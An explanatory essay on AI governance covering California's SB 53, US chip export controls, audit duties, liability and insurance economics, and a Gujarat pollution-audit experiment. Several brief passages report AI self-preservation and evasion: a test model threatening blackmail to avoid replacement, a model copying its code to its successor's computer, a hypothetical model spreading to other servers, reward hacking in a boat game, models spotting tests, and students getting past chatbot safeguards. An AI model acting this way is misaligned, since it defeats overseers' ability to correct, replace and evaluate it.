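# AI governance beyond machine learning: why it needs other disciplines and how non-technical students enter policy work

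## What AI governance is and who does it

AI governance consists of the laws, standards, institutions and company rules that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence (AI). Examples include a law requiring companies to report accidents, a published method for testing software, a government institute that examines new systems, and a company's own policy on when to hold back a release. AI policy work is paid or voluntary work to make, change, apply or contest those rules. Both a legislative aide who drafts a clause and a lobbyist who tries to have it removed do AI policy work.

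Much of this activity concerns privacy, copyright, bias and other harms AI already causes. Some of it concerns catastrophic AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes harm on the scale of mass death or lasting loss of human control. Such harm could come from misuse, accidents, or systems acting against their developers' intent.

### Three routes to catastrophe

The usual worry about misuse is that someone with bad intentions and no laboratory training gets expert help from a chatbot. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), in its staff's analysis of a state AI bill, described a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that tested this. Within an hour, students using several chatbots had bypassed the safeguards and obtained the names of four potential pandemic pathogens, with detailed protocols for making them. The exercise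 covered only access to information. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review with contributions from over 100 experts, that it is difficult to assess how much material obstacles still hold back people who want such weapons.

AI can cause harm by accident. For example, hospitals and banks might come to rely on the same two or three AI models, and a flaw in one would then affect all its users at once.

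The best-known example of an AI system acting against its developers' intent comes from a test. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, let a model learn that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an extramarital affair. The model signalled that it would blackmail the engineer. Because the researchers had constructed the scenario, the result is evidence that a model can behave this way, but gives little information about how often it would do so in ordinary use.

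Specialists disagree about how large these dangers are. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) says that experts differ on the probability. A House of Lords Library briefing for a debate in January 2026 reported disagreement about when, if ever, AI systems that actively undermine human control would become a significant risk. Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the abilities to do this but were improving in relevant ones, such as working without supervision. Their evidence was published before December 2025, so it predates the AI security incidents of 2026. *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* (Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues, 2023), written for British officials, contrasted AI with climate policy, where most climate scientists agree on the main danger even if they differ over remedies. AI experts had no such agreement,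 and the paper warned that indecision could stall useful measures while the loudest voices, often from industry, set the agenda.

Anyone who writes a law about catastrophe has to set a threshold for it. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) covers foreseeable risks of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. An earlier draft set the figure at 100 people, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Both thresholds are far below mass death. No experiment could have shown that 50 was right and 100 wrong, so legislators had to decide what the state should watch for.

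### A short technical vocabulary

A *model* is a program that has learned patterns from a very large set of examples, whereas ordinary software follows instructions that a programmer wrote. GPT-5 is a model, and ChatGPT is the product that OpenAI built around it and other models. *Training* is the process that produces a model. The developer runs text, images or sound through the model, and when it makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections inside it. These strengths are numbers called *model weights*. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model, and a company that has published them cannot undo the release.

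*Compute* is the processing power used to train or run a model. Bengio and colleagues report that the first and broadest stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and that building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The companies that train the most capable general-purpose models are called *frontier developers*. Lawmakers often use compute to identify them. California's threshold is 10^26 calculations, a one followed by 26 zeros. This is a total for the whole of training, but the Assembly committee's analysis, in describing an earlier bill, gives the figure as operations per second, which is a speed.

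*Reinforcement learning* is training by reward and penalty. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, once used it to train a system to play a boat-racing video game, with points as the reward. The system learned to circle in a harbour, ramming other boats and catching fire, because this scored more points than winning the race. The points did not accurately measure what Amodei wanted the system to do.

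A *model evaluation* tests what a model can do or how it behaves, such as a chemistry exam or the blackmail scenario. Bengio and colleagues warn that test results from before a model's release do not reliably predict what happens in use. Models have also become more likely to tell a test from real use, so an evaluator may miss a dangerous ability.

### From a laboratory finding to a rule in force

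California's act, known as SB 53 while it was a bill, left an unusually full paper trail that starts with researchers. Some work for frontier developers, as the team behind the blackmail test did, and others work outside them. In one study that California's legislative staff cited, a model due for replacement inserted its own code into the computer meant for its successor. Findings like these come out one at a time, in technical papers and company documents, and somebody has to judge what they mean together.

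In California an expert panel did that, but only after a first attempt at a law had failed. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill by the same legislator, Senator Scott Wiener, saying that any California rule "must be based on empirical evidence and science". He then asked for a report from three people: a co-director of a Stanford AI institute, the dean of Berkeley's computing college, and the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Their group published the report in June 2025. The draft's reviewers were less technical than the subject might suggest. Of the 24 whom Bommasani and colleagues list, eight gave a law school as their affiliation. Much of the report's argument also rests on history, including what tobacco companies concealed about smoking and how early choices affected the internet.

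Think tanks and advocates carry such material to the legislature. Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53. Trade unions, children's groups, AI safety organisations and Anthropic supported it. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations opposed it unless it was amended, and Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements* names OpenAI and Meta among the companies that lobbied against it. Both sides cited the expert report. Anthropic praised the bill for following the report's principle of "trust but verify", while the business groups quoted its caution against using company size to decide which developers the law covers, since a small firm can build a dangerous model.

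Legislative staff had to make sense of all this quickly. In the six days between the amended text of 5 September 2025 and the committee hearing on 11 September, the Assembly committee's staff produced a 29-page analysis. It explains what a frontier model is, summarises the laboratory findings, sets the panel's recommendations beside the clauses meant to carry them out, and gives the arguments of both sides. Most legislators will never read the studies behind it. *AI policy in the US government*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, explains that this gives staff influence because politicians don't have time to become expert in everything they vote on, so they rely on people they trust. In the US Congress, staff who work for one member handle that office's whole range of business, while committee staff specialise and are more involved in writing bills.

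Legislators make the actual decisions, and many are compromises. After the Senate passed SB 53 by 37 votes to 0, the bill's backers amended it to address opponents' concerns. They raised the annual revenue at which the heavier duties begin from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and dropped independent audits. Newsom signed the amended bill that September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

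After that, the work passes to agencies. Frontier developers must report serious incidents to the California Office of Emergency Services, which otherwise deals with fires and earthquakes. They have 15 days to do so. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* explains that the deadline is 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public. The attorney general handles penalties and receives reports from whistleblowers. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must advise the legislature each year on whether the law's definitions still fit the technology. 80,000 Hours argues that carrying out a policy is often a bigger bottleneck than thinking of one. It doesn't measure this, but the claim is plausible given that a single modest law creates new duties for three offices.

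Standards bodies fill in details that statutes leave open. SB 53, for example, does not prescribe a method for testing models. It requires large developers to publish a document describing how they manage catastrophic risk, including how they take account of national standards, international standards and accepted industry practice. What counts as a competent test will therefore depend a good deal on organisations that write standards, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department.

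Outside auditors check whether a company does what it has promised, and this is the weakest part of California's system. An earlier version of SB 53 required independent audits, but only from 2030, because the AI auditing industry needed time to grow, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained. The requirement was later dropped, though developers must still disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments. The final amendments also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, so an outside auditor who reports a danger has less protection under the act than an employee in a safety role. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objects that enforcement will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's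 suspicions. ARI was arguing against copying the law nationally, but the committee's own staff describe the same gap left by the missing audits.

Courts decide what a law means when people dispute its wording. The California Legislature authorised attorney's fees for whistleblowers who win lawsuits under the act, which gives employees a reason to bring cases. A judge may then have to decide whether a company's conduct posed a "specific and substantial danger" to the public, a phrase the business groups had already criticised as too subjective.

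A concern can also stall before it becomes law, even after researchers, advocates and parliamentary staff have done their part. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models and studies how to keep them under human control. In October 2025 MI5, the domestic intelligence service, named AI systems that evade oversight as a possible future threat. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the companies developing the most powerful models, but no such bill had appeared by the time the House of Lords Library wrote its briefing. In December 2025 the responsible minister told a parliamentary committee that she was considering action in specific areas rather than one large bill.

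### Who counts as non-technical

A non-technical student is one whose degree is not in computer science, machine learning or a closely related quantitative field. This includes students of law, history, political science, philosophy, languages and biology. Some of them have relevant scientific expertise. For example, a biologist is better placed than most programmers to judge whether a chatbot's advice about a pathogen would work.

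The label "non-technical" describes what someone studied, and people keep learning after they graduate. A lawyer who regularly reads system cards, the reports on testing and behaviour that developers publish with new models, soon knows more about those models than many software engineers do. An economist who programs can rerun a forecast of computing costs herself. Some careers combine technical and non-technical fields from the start. Among the California report's reviewers, Pamela Samuelson listed both Berkeley's law school and its computing college, and Gillian Hadfield held a post in computer science and in a school of government at Johns Hopkins.

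According to 80,000 Hours, most US government jobs in AI policy call for some mix of understanding how AI works, knowing how institutions run, and being good at building trust. A machine learning graduate may start with only the first, while a former campaign worker may have only the other two. This raises the questions of what knowledge each stage between the laboratory and the courtroom depends on, and how people with that knowledge come to work there.

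## What it takes to make a rule about AI work

A rule about AI needs something that officials can measure, wording that a judge can apply, a cost that companies can bear, and an agency that notices when companies break it. Different people usually supply these. The US restriction on selling AI chips to China is a good example of this division of labour, because officials got part of the rule wrong, rewrote it a year later and answered their critics in print. Laws that require frontier developers to undergo audits are newer and raise many of the same problems.

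### A chip built to fit the rule

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports of sensitive goods, announced the chip restrictions on 7 October 2022. It wanted to slow China's military modernisation, since AI models trained on advanced chips can help design weapons and run surveillance. Choosing that aim took knowledge of foreign policy and military affairs, and chip designers have no special insight into whether it justifies the lost sales.

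Regulators next had to define an advanced chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) covered a chip only if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and had a processing score of at least 4,800. The score is the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits (0s and 1s) of the numbers it works on. Longer numbers can be more precise. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers scores 4,800, and so does one that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers.

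The condition about exchanging data reflects how companies train large models. A single chip performing 300 trillion operations per second would need more than 10,000 years to reach the 10^26 operations in California's law. Ten thousand such chips would need slightly over a year, but only if they could exchange results quickly. According to Fortune (2023), the government singled out chips with fast connections because they are best suited to working together in data centres.

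Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, soon had a replacement ready. The new A800 exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second, compared with 600 for the A100, according to Silicon UK's *Nvidia Offers Slower Chip For China That Meets US Export Controls*. News of the chip came a month after the restrictions, and it was the first reported attempt by a US company to make advanced processors for China under them, according to Reuters' *Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets US export controls* (2022). Nvidia had some warning, because an earlier government ban had already put $400 million of expected quarterly sales at risk in August, as Fortune reported. 80,000 Hours' *Technical governance* describes the A800 as the same underlying design with one specification changed just enough to fall under the limit.

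Because the rule had two conditions, a company could escape it by designing a chip that failed only one, and could choose the one that mattered less to its customers. Anyone used to reading contracts could have spotted this, but it took engineers to work out how much the customers would lose. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that some chips outside the rule could train AI models nearly as well as those inside it.

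### The measure that replaced it

The revised rule took effect on 17 November 2023. It kept the threshold at 4,800 but dropped the condition about exchanging data. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that Nvidia had designed its chips for China around that condition. Nvidia had slowed only the A800's connections, so the chip's processing score was still as high as the A100's, and the rule now covered it.

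The Bureau of Industry and Security now called the score total processing performance and gave it a formula:

total processing performance = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of times per second, in trillions, that a chip can multiply two numbers and add the result to a third. Manufacturers count this as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. A chip with 150 MacTOPS is therefore listed on its datasheet at 300 trillion operations per second, and at 16 bits it scores 2 × 150 × 16 = 4,800. Anyone who doubles the datasheet figure again will wrongly get 9,600.

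The 2022 wording allowed larger errors. It used the bit length of the longest number going into or coming out of an operation. Some chips multiply 8-bit numbers but keep the running total in 32 bits, so on a literal reading their score could be four times too high. The 2023 formula uses only the bit length of the numbers that the chip multiplies. Both versions take the speed from the manufacturer's published claims, so exporters can calculate the score and officials can check it without laboratory tests.

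The new rule also guarded against buyers ordering more of a smaller chip instead. It uses *performance density*, which is total processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A data-centre chip needs a licence if its total processing performance is at least 4,800, or if it is at least 1,600 and the chip's performance density is at least 5.92. A chip just below these limits may fall into a lower tier, in which a seller to China must notify the bureau and wait up to 25 days to learn whether it objects. Here is how the 2023 thresholds apply to four imaginary data-centre chips, all working on 16-bit numbers.

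| Chip | Trillion operations per second | Total processing performance | Area (mm²) | Density | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large chip | 320 | 5,120 | 800 | 6.4 | Needs a licence |
| Half of the large chip | 160 | 2,560 | 400 | 6.4 | Needs a licence |
| Slower chip of full size | 160 | 2,560 | 800 | 3.2 | Seller must notify first |
| Quarter of the large chip | 80 | 1,280 | 200 | 6.4 | Outside these thresholds |

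Cutting the large chip in half lowers its score but leaves its density unchanged, so the half still needs a licence. A quarter of the chip falls below the floor of 1,600 and doesn't need one, so a determined buyer could order four times as many. In setting that floor, regulators in effect assumed that chips this weak are not worth assembling in such numbers. Engineers can judge how sound that assumption is. The choice was also partly economic, because a lower floor would have covered more ordinary electronics.

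### Words, borders and paperwork

The Bureau of Industry and Security received 43 relevant comments on the 2022 restrictions and sorted them into 78 topics. The last twelve topics all concern the limits on what Americans may do to support chipmaking in China, and they involve hardly any engineering. They include whether an employee who processes a payment but ships nothing needs a licence, and whether "support" includes teaching Chinese students at an American university. The bureau excluded some clerical work, published information and fundamental research. For delivery firms, it said the forbidden acts were delivering the item and authorising the delivery. One of the revised tests for chips depends on whether a company "designed or marketed" a chip for data centres, so an investigator would look at advertisements and contracts as well as circuits.

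Lawyers also determined how fast the government could move. A 2018 statute allowed the bureau to impose controls without first publishing a proposal, so it issued an interim rule and collected comments afterwards. Some companies wanted more consultation and a longer delay. The bureau replied that six months' notice would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile parts and equipment.

The cost of complying is harder to judge because the people who know most about it have a stake in the answer. One commenter claimed that the 2022 restrictions would require companies to analyse or label tens of millions of separate items. Another predicted that firms unsure of the rules would stop legitimate exports to be safe. The bureau denied that only a handful of experts could understand its work, but it did simplify the calculation.

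Then somebody has to run the system. By the time the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) held a public briefing, six days after announcing the restrictions, companies had sent in over 100 questions. The official in charge warned that some would go unanswered, and the bureau also had to train its own staff to give consistent answers. Drafting errors add to the work. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) corrected the entry for advanced chips less than a month after an earlier rule of the same name.

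Chinese companies' access to chips outside China was a different problem. By 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security had credible reports that these companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using chips in data centres abroad. To address the subsidiaries, it extended the controls to more countries and to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. For the data centres, it asked cloud companies, which rent out computing power, to comment on possible rules, including a duty to check who their customers are.

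More than two years later, in January 2026, the US House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to close the gap that let companies use controlled chips remotely, 80,000 Hours reports. To become law, the bill also had to pass the Senate and go to the president. A better performance formula would not have closed the remote-access gap, because the chip stays in its data centre and the issue is whether the law treats renting access to it like exporting it. If Congress decides that it should, cloud companies may need to know what their customers are computing as well as who they are, which would again require engineers.

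### A duty to be audited

Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026, which requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. California's legislators dropped an audit requirement from SB 53 that would have begun in 2030, but the state has passed legislation for a register of AI auditors.

Neither state had many precedents to copy. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) compared the February 2025 rules of six countries and the European Union. None fully required independent risk assessments of frontier models, although China, South Korea and the EU partly required them.

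An auditor's independence is mostly a legal matter. Someone has to decide whether a developer may choose and pay its own auditor, whether the auditor may also sell it advice, and how long a former employee must wait before inspecting old colleagues' work. Strict rules shrink the supply of auditors. Casper and colleagues cite research suggesting that the large majority of academic computer scientists have worked for big technology companies or taken money from them. A law that excluded them all would leave few people who could test a model. A register of auditors helps with administration, since a state can hardly follow up complaints about auditors it does not know exist, but being listed does not prove that an auditor can do the work.

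The expertise an audit needs depends on what it inspects. One kind of audit checks whether a company did what its safety document promised, such as running the tests, having the right executive approve the results, and fixing any faults. A person trained in law or accounting can do much of this from records. Another kind tests the model itself, for example by trying to get help with a pathogen, and for this the lawyer needs a biologist and a machine learning engineer. 80,000 Hours also mentions audits of how companies use compute and protect their information.

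A badly chosen test would cause the same trouble as the 600-gigabyte condition. Casper and colleagues cite a study of benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) that were supposed to measure whether an AI system is harmless. Many of them mainly reflected the system's general ability, so an auditor who relied on one could mistake a more capable model for a safer one.

Legislators must also decide what happens when a company fails an audit. They could make it publish the finding, pay a fine or delay a release. SB 53 caps the fine at $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with the law's heavier duties. Some companies would find paying the fine cheaper than fixing the fault. A power to stop releases would be a stronger deterrent, but the state would need staff who could read an audit quickly, hear the company's reply and defend their decision in court.

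Lawmakers must also decide who may sue. Under SB 53, only the attorney general can seek penalties, though whistleblowers can bring their own cases. If people harmed by a model could also sue over what an audit had found, enforcement would depend less on one office's budget. But the audit would also become evidence against the company, which would give its staff a reason to write less down. Casper and colleagues quote published legal advice that warns businesses about documents that could be used against them, such as an engineer's email about a possible design fault. They propose making safety documents compulsory and letting courts compare those of different developers.

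The same audit bill takes a larger share of revenue from a small company than from a large one. A $2 million audit would cost a company earning $500 million a year 0.4% of its revenue, and one earning $50 million 4%. This is a reason to cover only large developers, as Illinois does, though such a rule could miss a small firm with a dangerous model. Casper and colleagues think the burden of such duties is light, partly because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already publicly promised to do risk assessments. An outside audit is more demanding than that, because companies have to give outsiders access to confidential systems. Illinois may also have to defend its authority over companies based in other states, which is a legal question that machine learning can't settle.

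### How many of the failures are technical?

80,000 Hours argues that agreeing on a goal is the easy part of AI policy, and that success then depends on technical details, such as how a law defines a high-performance chip or how anyone verifies a safety claim. For example, Nvidia could for about a year sell China a chip built to escape the chip controls. Legal skill would not have helped officials judge whether a chip with slower connections could still train large models. A lawful, well-enforced rule can still achieve little if it measures the wrong thing.

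The same history counts against the stronger claim that most failures are technical. The Bureau of Industry and Security consulted its technical advisory committees before the 2022 restrictions, although it was in a hurry. It seems to have underestimated how a company with $400 million a quarter at stake would respond. Tax officials know this problem well, because where a tax rises at a certain engine size, carmakers sell engines just below it.

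Several of the other faults had little to do with engineering. The law had gaps in its coverage of the foreign subsidiaries and the rented chips. Exporters also complained about a clause that covered any other item on the control list that matched the performance of a restricted chip. They said it would be burdensome and perhaps impossible to apply, and the bureau replaced it with additions to nine named entries.

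One well-documented case shows what each kind of knowledge is for, though it can't show what share of failures is technical. Rule-makers need technical knowledge to ensure that a rule measures what they intend, and legal, economic and administrative knowledge to ensure that it is lawful, affordable and enforced. A government that lacks either kind will write bad rules, however much it has of the other.

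### Making rules before the evidence is in

Some people think governments should not write such rules yet. Casper and colleagues collected several demands for empirical evidence, including the one Governor Newsom made when he vetoed SB 1047. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, opposes any new kind of regulation until researchers understand what risk AI adds beyond that of existing computer systems. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argue that estimates of the probability of catastrophe aren't meaningful, because there are no past cases to calibrate them against. Rishi Bommasani, later a lead author of the California expert report, wrote with 16 others that "highly committal" policies should have to meet a high standard of evidence.

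A mistaken rule costs money and can be hard to repeal. Unless someone has measured the harm a rule is meant to reduce, nobody can tell whether it has worked.

Casper and colleagues reply by distinguishing *substantive regulation*, which limits what developers can do with their AI systems, from *process regulation*, which limits how they go about it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition facts on the packet is process regulation. Thin evidence may be a good reason to delay a ban, but not to delay a label, because the label is how people get the evidence. They propose 15 process measures, including government registration of frontier models, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and independent risk assessments.

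Casper and colleagues also doubt that waiting for more evidence would produce an unbiased picture. Companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023, the company never published a report on what had gone wrong. A run of successes can also mislead, as when the space shuttle Challenger completed nine flights before it exploded in 1986. And industries have used calls for more evidence to delay regulation, as tobacco companies did. Casper and colleagues add that five of Bommasani's co-authors had company ties that their article did not disclose. The article's website later added a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming them. These undisclosed ties are a reason to read the article carefully, but they don't make its argument wrong.

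In practice the two sides are closer than this suggests. SB 53, which its supporters defended by citing Bommasani's later report, mostly imposes duties about process. Its rules on safety plans, incident reports and whistleblowers all have counterparts among the 15 measures.

Audits are harder to classify, because whether they count as process rules depends on what happens when a model fails. If the company only has to publish the result, the audit works like a nutrition label. If the company can't release the model, the audit works like a ban, and people who want strong evidence before such a rule is made have a stronger case.

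Process rules also need thresholds. Casper and colleagues accept that compute is a poor proxy for danger, but think compute and cost may be the only workable proxies until governments can test models well. A developer could train a model just under a compute threshold, much as Nvidia designed a chip just under the limit on connections. But a badly placed registration threshold would do less damage than a badly placed export threshold, because it would lead to some unnecessary paperwork or an unregistered model rather than the export of chips the rule was meant to stop.

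The chip controls do not fit the advice to begin with process. The Bureau of Industry and Security began with a restriction, watched what companies did and rewrote the rule within about a year. It waited until then to add the notification procedure for weaker chips, which lets officials look at a sale before it goes ahead. It could have asked for notifications first and restricted sales later, but China would have kept whatever it bought in the meantime. Published model weights can't be taken back either. When a government can't undo the harm of waiting, it may have to restrict first and gather evidence from the results.

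## What each discipline contributes

The chip controls needed lawyers and economists as well as engineers. Work on catastrophic AI risk also needs other disciplines to explain how to check on a rival state, why careful organisations overlook dangers, and who has the right to take the risk.

### Law

Lawyers ask who is legally responsible for a harm, which official has the power to prevent it, and what the words of a rule require. They mainly read statutes and past judgments and argue over which earlier case a new one most resembles.

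A person who sues a company for negligence has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. Reasonable care is hard to define for AI because there is no long-settled practice to measure developers against. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that developers are creating one. When a frontier developer publicly acknowledges catastrophic risks and commits to safety standards, it strengthens the case that reasonable care means meeting those standards. On this view, US tort law, which covers compensation for injuries, could help enforce voluntary commitments, a possibility overlooked by people who call them unenforceable.

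Suppose a developer promises to test whether each new model can help people make toxins, skips the test to meet a launch date, and a customer then poisons someone with the model's help. The victim's lawyers could present the promise to the jury as the company's own account of what a careful developer does. They would still have to prove causation by showing that the model gave the poisoner something a textbook would not have, and that the skipped test would have revealed the problem. *Catastrophic Liability* points out that courts have failed to determine causation even in controlled medical settings. It expects greater difficulty with AI systems that act on their own in many fields, unless developers keep thorough records of how they built them.

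If a company's promises can be used against it in court, it has a reason to put less in writing, as it does with audit findings. SB 53 reduces this incentive by making safety plans compulsory, but the company still writes its own plan.

Lawyers also check whether an agency has the authority to act. This has mattered more in the United States since 2024, when the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. For 40 years, judges had accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. They must now decide for themselves what the statute means. An agency that stretched an old product safety law to cover model evaluations would therefore be more likely to lose a court challenge.

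A careful drafter can prevent some of these disputes. Suppose a law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and developers then learn to produce equally dangerous models with a tenth of the compute. The agency cannot lower the figure unless the law lets it. If the law only tells the agency to choose "an appropriate threshold", companies will argue about what is appropriate. A safer law would specify the starting figure, who may change it, and what evidence they must consider.

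Even well-drafted liability law compensates people only after the harm has happened, and courts can't collect money that the defendant doesn't have.

### Economics and insurance

Economists ask whether the people who decide how much care to take also suffer the harm from taking too little. They usually start with a model of the decision that leaves out most of the detail so that they can follow the incentives.

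*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) studies what happens when someone who causes harm can't pay for all of it. A person with $30,000 has no more to lose from a $100,000 judgment than from a $30,000 one. Shavell's larger example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets that decides to build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

The same reasoning applies to an AI developer. Suppose an accident would cause $100 billion of harm and the developer has assets of $10 billion. It could cut the probability of an accident from 1% to 0.5% by spending $200 million on precautions. Assume the developer is liable however careful it has been, a rule called *strict liability*, and cares only about its average financial result.

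Reduction in expected harm to society = 0.5% × $100 billion = $500 million

Reduction in the developer's expected loss = 0.5% × $10 billion = $50 million

The precautions cost $200 million and give society $500 million of protection, so they are worth buying. But they would save the developer only $50 million, so it does not buy them. The developer's assets would have to reach $40 billion for it to break even on the precautions.

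Under a negligence rule, a developer that takes proper care owes nothing, so the precautions would remove its whole expected loss of $100 million instead of half. That still doesn't justify spending $200 million, but the assets at which the precautions break even fall from $40 billion to $20 billion. Shavell proved that negligence gives some injurers a reason to take proper care when strict liability does not. But the court must know what proper care is, and for AI that is disputed.

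Economists have found that safety precautions cost a company slightly less than their price, because an accident that bankrupted the company would have taken that money anyway. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) explains that this discount matters little for rare catastrophes. For example, a 0.5% discount on $200 million of safety spending is $1 million.

Compulsory insurance could change the developer's decision. If the law required cover for the full $100 billion, and the insurer charged exactly the expected loss, the premium would be $1 billion without the precautions and $500 million with them. The developer would then save $500 million in premiums by spending $200 million on precautions. The developer would not buy this policy voluntarily, because nine-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on other people.

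All this depends on whether the insurer can see the developer's precautions. If it can't, it has to charge careful and careless developers the same, and a fully insured developer loses even its original $50 million incentive to be careful. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) also considers requiring companies to hold a minimum amount of assets. This gives them more to lose, but it can shut out small firms whose work would have been worthwhile.

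Insurers can also sell only a limited amount of cover to one company, which Trout puts at about $20 billion. With that much cover, the developer in the example would save $100 million on its premium and $50 million in its own expected losses, which is still less than the precautions cost.

| Arrangement | What the developer saves by taking precautions | Does it spend $200 million? |
|---|---|---|
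| Strict liability, no insurance | $50 million | No |
| Negligence, no insurance | $100 million | No |
| Strict liability, $20 billion of cover, insurer sees precautions | $150 million | No |
| Strict liability, $100 billion of cover, insurer sees precautions | $500 million | Yes |
| Strict liability, $100 billion of cover, insurer can't see precautions | Nothing | No |

Trout asked whether a $20 billion claim would bankrupt today's AI developers. He thought bankruptcy was very unlikely for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, and plausible for smaller companies such as Mistral and Cohere. For OpenAI and Anthropic, much would depend on whether investors put in more money after a disaster. His figures date from mid-2025, and both companies have grown quickly since. Even a company that could survive a $20 billion claim might be unable to pay for the damage from a pandemic.

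Trout had previously treated inability to pay as the industry's main problem, and was surprised to conclude that it was not. He now gives more weight to the race for market share, founders' overconfidence, and competitors' ability to benefit from safety research they did not fund. He finds these problems worst for catastrophes whose victims are not customers, because bystanders cannot protect themselves by avoiding a product they think is unsafe. One of his examples is a model, still in testing, that copies itself to other servers and commits major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down.

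Trout proposes requiring a few major developers to insure against catastrophes with a specialised insurer, ideally one they own jointly. He works for a company that underwrites AI risks and could benefit from such a law, though he says it did not fund the research.

Insurance can't do much about misuse, since nobody can insure themselves for an attack they intend to carry out. It's also unclear whether the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1%, 0.5% or something very different. Economists can often say which way a rule will push a company, but without knowing that probability they can't say how large the premium or the fine should be.

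### Accounting and development economics

Insurers and regulators who want to check a developer's precautions need inspectors. Accountants have long worried about inspectors whose fee next year depends on the company they inspect. Development economists, who study poverty and government in poorer countries, often test a remedy by introducing it in randomly chosen places and comparing them with the rest.

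*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied environmental audits in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute had needed a yearly report from an outside auditor. The plants in the study chose and paid private audit firms. The system had safeguards on paper. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not inspect the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for filing false reports.

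These safeguards did not keep the auditors honest. Plants that reported a payment had paid about 24,000 rupees on average (roughly $480 at the time), while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. For 24,000 rupees, many auditors could not have taken all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system and left 240 under the old one. Plants in the new system had to accept an auditor whom the researchers picked at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges then repeated 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit,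 and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

To check how honestly auditors reported under the old system, the colleges also took readings at a sample of the plants still using it. Auditors had reported that 7% of those plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles such as soot, but the colleges found that 59% did. The auditors' false readings tended to be just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention. In all, 73% of the auditors' figures lay between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the colleges' figures.

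Under the old system, 29% of readings across all pollutants falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. The new system cut these false readings by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from hiring better people.

Average pollution from the plants then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount compared with the spread between plants. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Honest audits made a difference where plants had reason to fear the regulator's response, which Duflo and colleagues trace to how the regulator used its powers. It threatened closure or cut off power in under 10% of cases when a plant exceeded a limit by less than half, but in over 70% when a plant was more than ten times over.

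Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They also warn that the benefits might shrink over time, for example if the people repeating the measurements began to collude with the auditors. Gujarat's officials were convinced enough to adopt random assignment in 2015, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* by J-PAL, the experimenters' own research network. 3ie, which supported the research, adds that the regulator's revised scheme cited the study's findings.

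AI auditors have the same conflict of interest when a developer chooses and pays them, because they have a reason to please it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends public registers of conflicts and limits on staff moves and side business. It also notes that many experts on frontier AI own shares in the companies they would be judging. These precautions are sensible, but similar rules in Gujarat failed while the plants still chose and paid their auditors.

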